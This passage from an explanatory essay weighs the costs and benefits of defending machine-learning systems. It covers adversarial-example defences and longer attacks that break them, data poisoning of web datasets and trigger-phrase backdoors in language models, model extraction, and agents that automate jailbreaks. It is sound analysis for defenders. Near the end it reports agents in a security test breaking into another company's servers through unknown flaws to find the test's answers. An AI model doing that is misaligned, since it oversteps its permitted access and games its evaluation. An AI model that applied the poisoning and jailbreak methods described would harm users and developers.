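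Let p be the share of inputs that carry the attack in question. Let L be the accuracy that the model loses on ordinary inputs when its designers add the defence, and G the accuracy that it gains on attacked inputs. The defence causes extra errors on a share (1 − p) × L of all inputs and prevents errors on a share p × G. It reduces the total number of errors if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as

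p > L / (L + G)

If a defence doesn't lower accuracy on clean inputs, any attacks at all justify using it. If it lowers accuracy on clean inputs by one point and raises accuracy on attacked inputs by nine, it is justified only when attacks make up more than 10% of inputs.

The 7.1% figure in Gilmer and colleagues is a threshold of this kind. It belongs to a defence that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier gives each possible label a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Kannan and colleagues trained a model on pairs of images, each with an ordinary photograph and an attacked version of it, and added a penalty whenever the two produced different scores:

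training loss + λ × average difference between the scores of each pair

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. They then attacked it with full knowledge of the model, changing no pixel by more than 16 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary model labelled 0.7% of the attacked photographs correctly, and the defended one 27.9%. On ordinary photographs, the defended model's accuracy dropped slightly, to 72%.

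G is therefore 27.2 points. Kannan and colleagues don't give L alongside these results, but if the 7.1% threshold was calculated from the same accuracies, L must have been about 2.1 points. The threshold is sensitive to L, and a loss of 6 points would have raised it to 18%.

A defence can make a model more robust and still never be the best choice. Gilmer and colleagues make the same comparison for a second defence, which trains on attacked images without the penalty. It did better than the paired defence on ordinary photographs and better than the undefended model under attack. But it was not the best of the three at any value of p, because the undefended model was better when attacks were rare and the paired defence was better when they were common.

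If these accuracies carried over to road signs, and one sign in a thousand had a sticker of the right kind, the defence would cause far more errors than it prevented. Out of 100,000 signs, the defended model would misread 27 fewer of the 100 signs with stickers but about 2,100 more of the ordinary ones.

Hostile inputs make up a much larger share of what phishing filters receive, but p includes only the attack that the defence was built for. If one phishing page in twenty used a computed pattern and the rest used blurred logos, p would be 5% even if every page the filter checked were phishing. A defence with a threshold of 7.1% would never be worth using unless it also helped against the blurred logos. The earlier steps of the easier-alternative argument matter here because p shrinks as attackers' preference for another route grows.

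The threshold falls if errors under attack do more damage than ordinary ones. If each is k times as bad, the condition becomes

p > L / (L + k × G)

With L at 2.1 points and G at 27.2, the threshold is about 0.8% when k is 10 and about 0.08% when k is 100. Values of k this high are plausible in some businesses. Raff and colleagues give the example of software that approves a loan by mistake. An honest customer may return the money, or a court can force him to, but a criminal will have moved it abroad or laundered it. On the road, an attacker can choose the busiest intersection, while ordinary errors happen wherever the light is bad. Anyone who rejects a defence because attacks are rare should therefore say how much worse than an ordinary error they assume an attack to be.

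### How a longer attack changed the threshold

In July 2018, the same month in which Gilmer and colleagues published their critique, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reported an attack on a model that Kannan and colleagues had released. The attack kept to the rules behind the 27.9% figure, with the same limit on the change to each pixel and a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. The model labelled only 0.6% of the attacked images correctly, and returned the attacker's chosen label for 98.6% of them. When the attack could succeed with any wrong label, the model got 0.1% right.

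Engstrom and colleagues mostly let the attack run for longer. The attack takes many small steps, each in the direction that brings the model closer to the error the attacker wants. Kannan and colleagues had used at most ten steps in their experiments, and the evaluation code they released took 20 by default. Engstrom and colleagues found that 100 steps made the model much less accurate, and they let their own attack take up to 1,000. The defence had made the surface that the attack searches bumpier, which slowed the search but did not remove the errors. The title of *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) describes the problem fairly.

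Under the stronger attack, the undefended model's accuracy was also roughly zero, so G shrinks from 27.2 points to 0.6 at most. If L is still 2.1 points, the threshold rises from 7.1% to about 78%, or to about 95% using the 0.1% figure. A designer who had accepted the defence because he expected 10% of inputs to be attacks would have made the wrong decision, although his reasoning was sound.

Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that their own published figures came from different, unreleased models. The 78% therefore combines numbers from different networks and is only a rough indication. The original 7.1% is also unreliable, because those models had been tested only against the short attack.

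The defence forced the attacker to take perhaps a hundred times as many steps, but a computer does the extra work, which is a small burden compared with the expertise that the attack already needed. The true increase from c to c′ was therefore small. This is why robust accuracy is easy to misread. It is the share of inputs a model handles correctly when the attacker makes a given amount of effort, and it doesn't measure how much a little more effort would achieve.

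Gilmer and colleagues count 18 earlier defences that three papers had shown to be weaker than their inventors reported. They suggest checking whether a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. A stronger attacker can always use the weaker one's methods, so such a result means the test was flawed.

### The test set attack

The attacker may also have an easier route through the same model. Researchers measure ordinary accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that the model didn't see in training. Nearly every model gets some of these wrong. In the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered examples until the model gets one wrong. If the error rate is e, this takes 1/e attempts on average, which is 20 attempts at 5% and about 17 at 6%.

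A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy therefore makes this attack easier. The implied loss of 2.1 points would have slightly reduced the number of ordinary photographs an attacker needed to find an error in the ImageNet model, from about 3.9 without the defence to about 3.6 with it.

Defending the wrong route gained nothing in the earlier examples, but it can also do harm by making the attacker's cheapest route cheaper. Suppose that each attempt at the test set attack costs the attacker £2 and that a computed perturbation costs £200. With an error rate of 5%, the test set attack costs him £40 on average, so he uses it. The designers then add a defence that raises the cost of the perturbation to £1,000 but increases the error rate to 6%. The test set attack now costs him about £33, so the defence has saved him about £7.

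Gilmer and colleagues tried other simple ways to fool a model that reads handwritten digits. The model had the best defence available at the time, and nobody had broken it under the usual limit on changes to each pixel. They ignored that limit and changed only the background, so that a person could still read the digit, and the model got every image wrong. They also drew a single straight line across the image at a random angle. This required no knowledge of the model, and it took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

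The test set attack is no use to some attackers, such as a publisher who needs to get one particular advertisement past a blocker, or somebody who needs a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign.

Goodfellow also disagreed with his co-authors about how much ordinary test errors reveal about security. In a separate passage of their paper, he argues that it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error, whether he can repeat it, and whether it works on other models. A computed perturbation can be predictable in a way that a random mistake is not. He thinks designers should estimate the conditions the model will really face, because it is usually too optimistic to assume there is never an attacker and too pessimistic to assume there always is one. This is a good argument against judging a defence only by its effect on ordinary accuracy, but designers still have to estimate p.

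### Fixing the system around the model

Raff and colleagues start from a similar calculation and conclude that most companies should leave the model alone and change what surrounds it. They assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and that a robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones. If A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that robustness costs, and all errors are equally bad, the two models break even when

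A × p = z

For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 points, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. This is a special case of the earlier threshold, with L equal to z and G equal to A − z. It favours robust models. For the ImageNet defence, it assumes that the defended model would get about 72% of attacked images right, which gives a threshold of about 2.8%, but even the original tests found only 27.9% accuracy on those images.

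They then add the cost of training. A robust model can easily need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary one, and companies that retrain every quarter have to pay this each time. If D is the extra cost, c now stands for the cost of an error, and N is the number of predictions before the next retraining, the robust model pays only if

N × c × (A × p − z) > D

Suppose a model is 95% accurate, 2% of its inputs are attacks, and each error costs £1. If a defence costs £90,000 and lowers accuracy by one percentage point, the company needs to make ten million predictions to recover the cost. Few companies seem prepared for the work. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 firms in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

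The formula alone doesn't support their advice, which depends mainly on their view that p is low for most companies. They chose the values for different kinds of attack partly by judgement. They also write that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, and that this makes it a poor investment. Their formula implies the opposite, because the benefit, A × p − z, grows with A when p and z are fixed.

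Their suggestions for the surrounding system are better supported. A company can require a credit card or a security key to use the model, which makes repeated attempts more expensive. It can add handwritten rules, or retrain often enough that an attack stops working soon after someone develops it. It can also digitally sign each training example and its label, so that a later change to either is obvious. Most of these measures affect both attackers who guess and those who calculate, so they have the same advantage as the map.

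They also recommend that staff carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions, which helps to measure p. If p were 1%, the chance of finding no attacks in 300 randomly chosen inputs would be about 5%, so finding none in a sample of that size is fairly good evidence that p is lower. The staff have to recognise the attacks, but if an attack succeeded, they would at least notice that the label was wrong.

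Raff and colleagues apply these ideas to eight cases that others had described as real or practical attacks. In one, criminals in China used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a government face check, then collected $77 million on false invoices. A more robust face model might have helped, but Raff and colleagues would rather make people register in person and give them a cryptographic key. In another, researchers printed a pattern to wear on a hat that hides the wearer's face from recognition software. A guard would notice the pattern and could crop it out of the picture.

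Raff and colleagues see a need for robust machine learning in only two of the eight cases. One involved Cylance, an antivirus program. Researchers took the product apart, found strings of text that it treated as a sign of safe software, and added them to malicious files. Anyone can buy the program and study it, so the company can't restrict who experiments on it, and Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the few workable defences. The other case involved a face recognition company that had left its code and training data open online. Robustness would have been a second line of defence there, after ordinary security had failed.

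A road sign is more like the antivirus program than the invoice system in one respect, because a car can't require a credit card from whoever put up the sign. But the car's designers can add a map or more cautious controls, and they need some such safeguard for missing signs anyway. These safeguards weaken the case for a robust classifier but don't remove it. If the map prevents nine out of ten misread signs from causing harm, the average cost of an error falls from £1 to 10p, and the company in the example needs a hundred million predictions instead of ten million to recover the cost of training.

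## When the attack itself is cheap

Comparing routes to a harm depends on the resources each one takes, and researchers have sometimes overestimated the resources needed to attack machine learning. If an attack is easier than they thought, defending against it can become more or less valuable. If the attack becomes the easiest route to some harm, a defence that didn't help while attackers had an easier route begins to help. The attack will probably also become more common, which makes it easier to justify a robust model that makes extra errors on ordinary inputs. But if each try takes almost no resources, stopping most of them may achieve very little, because the attacker can keep trying until one works.

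### Sixty dollars of lapsed web domains

For years, researchers studying data poisoning assumed that an attacker already controlled part of the training data, and studied what the attacker could do with it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that this research had ignored how the attacker would get that control. They knew of no real attack on a dataset collected from the web, and suggest that this omission may be one reason.

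Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, so anyone who trains a model on one has to download the images, perhaps years after the list was made. By then some of the domains have lapsed, and whoever buys them controls what the addresses return. At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images, cost no more than $60 a year. Earlier studies had found that share was enough for some attacks.

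The $60 buys a share of the data, but not necessarily a working attack. The buyer can change the images but not their captions, so he needs images whose captions suit his purpose. For their test, Carlini and colleagues chose captions from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total, and replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, about one in 400,000. When they trained a model on this copy, the attack changed the model's label for a chosen picture 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to make a filter for indecent images flag a chosen picture, succeeded over 90% of the time. So $1,000 is a fairer estimate of the price than $60, but it is still very little for an attack that needs no access to the company training the model.

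The defence also takes little effort. The dataset's maintainers publish a hash of each image, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The download software discards any image that doesn't match its hash. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. The maintainers did this even though the researchers had found no signs of the attack in the two datasets they searched. Publishing the hashes was so easy that the maintainers didn't need to settle whether attackers would prefer some other method.

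Checking the hashes has a bigger downside for the people who train models. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the rest for ordinary reasons. A strict check would throw away 62% of the images still available in order to stop an attack that nobody is known to have carried out. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

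### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers who studied poisoning in language models also tended to think in percentages. One earlier study assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training text. If he needs a share s of a dataset of D tokens (words or fragments of words), and each of his documents contains m tokens, he has to plant

s × D / m

documents. The number grows with the dataset, so the attack should become impractical for large models.

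Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase, and behave normally otherwise.

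The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The table compares this with the old assumption, using the experiment's average of 1,680 tokens per planted document.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed at 0.1% | Documents that were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
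| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 250 |

For the largest model, the old assumption was about 600 times too high. It also had the trend wrong, because a bigger dataset has more places where an attacker can plant text, while the amount he has to plant stays roughly the same. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave existing models further training, with planted examples that taught them to answer harmful requests containing the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many planted examples the attack needed.

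A defence therefore has to detect a small number of planted documents, even in a very large training set. A check that raises an alarm only when suspicious text reaches 0.01% of the data would let through about 15,000 planted documents in the largest model's training set, 60 times as many as the attacker needs.

But an attack that needs few documents can still be hard to carry out. The attacker has to get his documents into the training set and past any filters, and the study doesn't measure how hard that is. Gibberish after a trigger is a simple behaviour to plant, and it is useful only to somebody who can get the trigger in front of the model. More complicated behaviour might need more documents. Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack, and they didn't test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related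 experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

### Part of a commercial model for a few hundred dollars

Companies that sell access to language models usually keep the models' internal numbers secret. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a paying customer could work out from the models' answers. The last layer of a language model converts a fairly short list of numbers into a score for every token the model might write next. The scores therefore vary in only as many independent ways as the list has numbers, and a customer who collects enough scores can work out the list's length, called the hidden dimension.

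With OpenAI's permission, the team spent $4 and $12 to recover the complete last layer of two of the company's older models, ada and babbage, apart from some ambiguity that doesn't affect the models' answers. For two versions of the newer gpt-3.5-turbo, it spent $200 and $800 to recover only the hidden dimension. The team estimated that recovering the complete layers would have cost about $2,000 and $8,000.

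OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack had relied on two features that let customers adjust the scores and see the resulting probabilities, and it was about ten times cheaper for a customer who could use both. Some customers had good uses for these features, so the fix had a downside.

Few attackers would have had a reason to pay even these prices. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer. They left open whether this kind of theft is worse than training another model on the original's answers, which customers can already do and which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing. Somebody who wants to copy the model's abilities would do better to collect answers, even if the extraction attack were free. The fix was worth making mainly because it was easy and because somebody might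 later have extended the attack to more of the model.

### When another try costs nothing

A low price helps an attacker most when he can try repeatedly. Suppose that a defence stops each try with probability s, and that the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − sⁿ

If a defence stops 70% of tries, an attacker gets through 30% of the time with one try, 51% with two, 76% with four and 97% with ten. Even a defence that stops 99% of tries fails 78% of the time against an attacker who leaves a program running overnight to make 150 tries.

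If the defence stops a fraction s of tries, the attacker needs 1/(1 − s) tries on average, as in the test set attack. Improving the defence from 70% to 99% raises this from about three to 100. That helps a lot if each try costs £50, but hardly at all if tries are free.

In practice, tries are often not independent, which helps the defender. Suppose a defence stops every try against 40% of targets and half of the tries against the rest. It still stops 70% of tries overall, but an attacker who tries four times on each target now succeeds against only 56% of them, and more tries can never raise that above 60%. A reader told only that a defence stops 70% of attacks can't tell whether the tries are independent. The hash check is better than either kind of defence because it rejects an altered image every time, so the attacker gains nothing by altering it again.

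Limits on attempts restore much of a weak defence's value. If the attacker in the first example gets only two tries, his chance falls from 76% to 51%. A ban works similarly. If each failed try leads to a permanent ban with probability b, and he otherwise keeps going, his chance of ever succeeding is

(1 − s) / (1 − s + s × b)

Without bans, the attacker always succeeds eventually. If half of his failures lead to a ban, he succeeds 46% of the time, and if all of them do, he succeeds 30% of the time.

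It is hard to keep the attacker out, since he can open another account. The 2024 study of model extraction considers limiting suspicious queries, but notes that to stop people from spreading them over many accounts, a company would have to pool all its users' records, which threatens their privacy. It adds that tools for detecting malicious queries have often failed once attackers adapted to them. Limits can still reduce the damage. In their work on poisoning, Carlini and colleagues estimated that vandals could have got false edits into 6.5% of the documents in an archived copy of English Wikipedia, but expected edit limits and bans to keep the real figure lower.

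Limiting the number of attempts doesn't help if the attacker can practise on his own copy of the model, as a publisher can with an ad-blocker. The ad-blocker's makers will see only the version of the attack that works. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can at least count the failed attempts.

### What a failed try has to cost

An attacker who can always open another account will do so as long as the attack pays. Let V be his payoff from one success, k the cost of each try, and a the cost of replacing a banned account. On average, he spends

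(k + s × b × a) / (1 − s)

for each success, and the attack is profitable if this is less than V.

Suppose a success is worth £50, each try costs 10p, a new account costs £20, and half of failed tries lead to a ban.

| Share of tries stopped | Cost of a success without bans | Cost of a success with bans |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | £0.33 | £23.67 |
| 80% | £0.50 | £40.50 |
| 90% | £1.00 | £91.00 |
| 99% | £10.00 | £1,000.00 |

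Without bans, none of these defences makes the attack unprofitable. With bans, the one that stops 90% of tries does. Setting the cost equal to V gives the share that a defence has to stop before the attacker only breaks even:

s = (V − k) / (V + b × a)

The model would have to stop 99.8% of tries without bans, and 83% with them. Perhaps nobody knows how to build a model that stops 99.8%, but 83% might be achievable. The two measures also make each other more valuable. Improving the model from stopping 70% of tries to stopping 90% adds 67p to the attacker's cost per success without bans, and £67 with them. Somebody who tested the improved model without bans would conclude that the improvement was worthless.

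A penalty has the same effect as a ban if it costs the attacker as much on average. In this example, a failure costs him an average of £10 in lost accounts, so a 1% chance of a £1,000 fine would have the same effect. Attacks on objects in public places usually carry a penalty of this kind. Someone who tests stickers on a real stop sign risks being seen each time, although he can avoid most of that risk by practising on his own sign and car.

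Bans also hurt honest customers. If a service has a million of them and wrongly bans one in 2,000, it loses 500, which may cost it more than the attacks do.

### Whether AI lowers the skill needed

Each try in the example above costs 10p, but somebody first has to know how to make one. Lack of skill has probably kept many people from attacking machine-learning models, and AI can now supply some of that skill. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench*, using defences against adversarial examples. They collected 51 working versions of defences from research papers, and 24 more that somebody had rewritten as clear exercises for students. They then asked AI agents, which are language models that can run code and act on the results, to break the defences. An attack counted as a success if it cut the defended model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

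The agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%). It did much worse on the 51 real defences in their original research code, where the paper's figures vary between 6 and 9 broken. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, broke the most real defences, with 11 (21%), but only 13 of the exercises. Many of the failures came from awkward code. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version didn't have.

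The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At the highest price, and counting failed attempts, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost at most about $17 for each real defence it broke. These figures leave out a lot of human work. The researchers started with 211 defences and could not get most of them to run after a few hours' work on each. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the team had to build an agent that divided the attack into four steps.

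Agents have improved greatly since then. In *Claudini* (2026), they invented attack methods instead of only applying known ones. They started with a library of more than 30 published methods, wrote new versions, tested them and repeated the process without human help. The best new method got 80% of the test requests past a filter that OpenAI had released for judging whether messages are safe, compared with 48% for the best published method. Against a version of a Meta model that researchers had trained to resist prompt injection, the best new method succeeded every time and the best earlier one 82% of the time, although the agents had developed the new method on unrelated models. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026) applies a similar process to attacks that reveal whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

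The agents in *Claudini* mostly recombined and adjusted published ideas, and they did much worse when they started with only one earlier method. The attacks therefore still depended on expert work, but that work was already public. They also require full access to the target model, so they work directly on models that anyone can download but not on models that a company keeps on its servers.

Defenders can use the same agents. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should have to survive this kind of automated attack before anyone relies on it. Such a test might have exposed Kannan and colleagues' paired defence, which failed against a longer attack. If a test costs a few dollars, a company has little excuse for installing a defence that any attacker could break for the same price.

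### Small targets that begin to pay

AI can also make an attack profitable without making it any more likely to succeed. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula for what an attack on ordinary software is worth to a criminal:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and developing the attack

Criminals have mostly ignored programs with few users, because finding a flaw takes an expert's time however many people use the program. Researchers gave a language model the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54 of them, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of which were severe. The model cost $270 to run, or $90 for each severe flaw.

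Carlini and colleagues judged that this was probably not yet profitable. Companies with millions of users pay an average reward of only $501 for a flaw of the same general type, so one in a program with a few hundred users can't be worth much. Checking the 54 reports would add $1,080, four times the cost of the model, if a person earning $60 an hour spent 20 minutes on each. A criminal would then have spent $450 on each severe flaw and would need at least 45 cents from every user to recover that, even if he reached all 1,000. If a model did the checking for almost nothing, he would need 9 cents.

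Mistakes by the model hardly change this. If one attack in ten fails because the flaw doesn't exist, the criminal loses about a tenth of his income. Model prices have also fallen quickly. In one of the study's tests, finding passwords in old emails, a small OpenAI model did better than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price.

The same change helps the attacker who lost money by paying £1 for each dog's name. He breaks even at 25p a name, so if a language model can find the million names for 10p each, he makes a profit of £150,000. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that the same applies to computer systems that attackers used to ignore, because agents can attack many of them at once, which can be profitable even if most attempts fail.

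AI doesn't necessarily make attacks on models more attractive than other attacks, because it makes the others easier too. *ExploitGym* (2026) tested whether agents could turn known software flaws into working attacks. With standard protections switched off and a two-hour time limit, the two best agents exploited 157 and 120 of the flaws. The protections reduced their success substantially but not to zero. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test used previously unknown flaws to get around network restrictions and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the test's solutions, according to *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026). The same study compared how well AI systems attack software and how well they repair it. Which they did better depended on the program, the AI system and the type of flaw.

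A difficult attack becomes the easiest option only if its difficulty falls by more than that of the alternatives. If AI makes breaking into a car company's computers as easy as designing a sticker that makes a car misread a sign, an intruder still has no reason to choose the sticker. AI can make the sticker attack easier relative to pushing the sign over, because most of the difficulty of the sticker attack is the expertise it takes, while pushing a sign over takes none, but the attacker still has to go to the intersection and put the sticker up.

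## The argument applied to jailbreaks of language models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. People who doubt that preventing jailbreaks is worth the trouble usually argue that the forbidden information may be easier to get elsewhere, either on the web or from an open model, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download. AI companies have also included a version of this argument in their safety policies, for cases where a competitor releases a similar model with weaker safeguards.

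A jailbreak does no harm by itself, because the attacker still has to write the malicious software or do the laboratory work. Its importance depends on how much the model's help improves his chances compared with the help he could get elsewhere.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a system adds beyond what people could already do without it. Suppose that n people attempt some harm, that each succeeds with probability p₀ without the system and p₁ with it, and that a success does damage D. The marginal risk is

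n × (p₁ − p₀) × D

or more if the system also tempts people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. This puts a ceiling on the value of preventing jailbreaks, because even a safeguard that nobody could break would prevent only the harm that the model adds. If the web already gives an attacker everything the model would, p₁ equals p₀ and the safeguard gains nothing, just as a better classifier gained nothing while the stop sign was easy to push over.

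Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of the harm already exists without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given the existing risk and defences.
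5. Estimate how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

The steps also apply to jailbreaks, because a jailbroken model temporarily lacks safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against the steps and found six incomplete. They stress that these six can't show by themselves that open models increase the harm, though being incomplete doesn't make them wrong. The same standard applies to the claim that the information is on the web, which covers part of the second step and omits the fourth.

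They worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that automatically finds security flaws, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and there was no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully for this purpose. They judged the risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but somebody can adapt an open image model to a particular person and then make them with hardly any skill. The models run on a phone or a laptop, and people had already used them to hurt others. An easier-alternative argument based on Photoshop would have failed here because Photoshop, though open to everyone in principle, took skill that most people lacked.

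The low rating for security flaws dates from February 2024 and was based on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the newest tools. It shouldn't be applied to current models without a new assessment. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that the then-upcoming Astra system might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity capabilities.

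For biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the relevant information compared with the internet. They add that information might not be the main obstacle. This second point supports the critics less than it seems to, because if people fail at carrying out the work, a model that answers questions about a failed experiment might help them where a web page with the right facts would not.

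### A trial with 153 novices

Testing whether a model helps with the work requires a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

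The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Those models ran without their safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, so this group had roughly what a successful jailbreak would provide. The trial measures how much a jailbreak helps a novice, but not how hard it is to achieve one.

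The main test was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) did so, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). At first glance, this strongly supports the critics, because participants with only the internet did at least as well as those who also had models without safeguards.

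But there were only nine successes in total, so the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success to a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculate that, at the success rate seen in the internet group, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual approximation, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

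Because the main test was weak, they also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it less reliable than a planned one. The analysis suggests that a person with a language model is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It gives an 85.5% probability that language models help at all.

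The trial's details also suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the language-model group succeeded about six days sooner. The language-model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps into which the researchers divided the work. The models were less helpful for assembling DNA, because they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because videos show what to do with one's hands.

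The ratio matters because the harm could be so large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year tried to make a biological weapon and that each had one chance in 1,000 of succeeding using only the internet. They would succeed about once every ten years. If unguarded models multiplied each person's chance by 1.42, there would be one more success every 24 years. At the upper end of the interval, 2.62, there would be one more every six years, and at the lower end the models would prevent some successes. We therefore can't tell from this trial whether a safeguard would be among the most valuable things a company does or pointless.

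The trial's ratio also can't simply go into such a calculation, because it describes single laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues left out the work of getting materials and setting up the laboratory, made some tasks easier than the real ones, and didn't ask anyone to combine the steps into one project.

The larger limitation is the trial's date. The models were the best available in mid-2025, and two of the strongest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were released only after the trial had begun. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". They mention newer biology software that makes far fewer errors with genetic sequences, one of the areas where the models in the trial gave poor help. Better software won't give a novice manual skill, so not every obstacle will shrink at the same rate. But a trial of models from the summer of 2025 can't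 show how much the models of late 2026 would help, and people are also getting better at using them.

### When an open model will answer

A similar trial today would need a control group with access to open models as well as the web, because someone who can't jailbreak a company's newest model can download an open one. Developers train many open models to refuse harmful requests too, but anyone who has the weights can train that behaviour away. No company could then notice what the user is asking or close his account. By the substitutes test from the card-skimming comparison, the open model does better than a jailbreak on secrecy and on the risk of being caught, but worse on ability.

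Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index of general ability. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and 7 points, so there was no sign of open models catching up.

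The open-model version of the argument therefore holds for old abilities but not for new ones. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a four-month lag implies that open models of similar general ability existed by about the end of that year. An attacker would therefore gain little now by jailbreaking one of the models in the laboratory trial. But an ability that first appeared in a closed model last month probably has no open equivalent yet, so an attacker who can't jailbreak that model has only the tools that were available before it came out.

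Four months is an average over many abilities, and the lag can be longer for the ones that matter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, from October 2026, of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Neither number is a guarantee, because a single unexpected release could end the lag for some ability. The developer could not undo the release, since copies of the weights would stay in circulation.

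If a safeguard prevents an amount of harm h each month while no open equivalent exists, and the lag is L months, it prevents

h × L

in total. With a lag of four months, this may seem a poor return on a difficult piece of research. But a company that releases a better model every few months starts a new period each time, so at any moment there is some ability that only the safeguards keep from attackers. The delay is also useful in itself. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, the companies that maintain the software can use those months to find and repair them first. Kapoor and colleagues' low rating for automated flaw-finding assumed exactly this kind of head start for defenders, so a safeguard that preserves the head start helps to keep the marginal risk of later open models low.

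The two sides of this dispute can also cite each other. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a closed model isn't automatically safer than an open one, because its safeguards can fail. A developer who wants to publish weights can therefore argue that attackers would just jailbreak a closed model instead, while someone who thinks preventing jailbreaks is pointless can argue that attackers would just use an open one. Both may be correct as long as both routes are available, as with the stop sign when the push and the van are equally easy.

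### The price of a jailbreak

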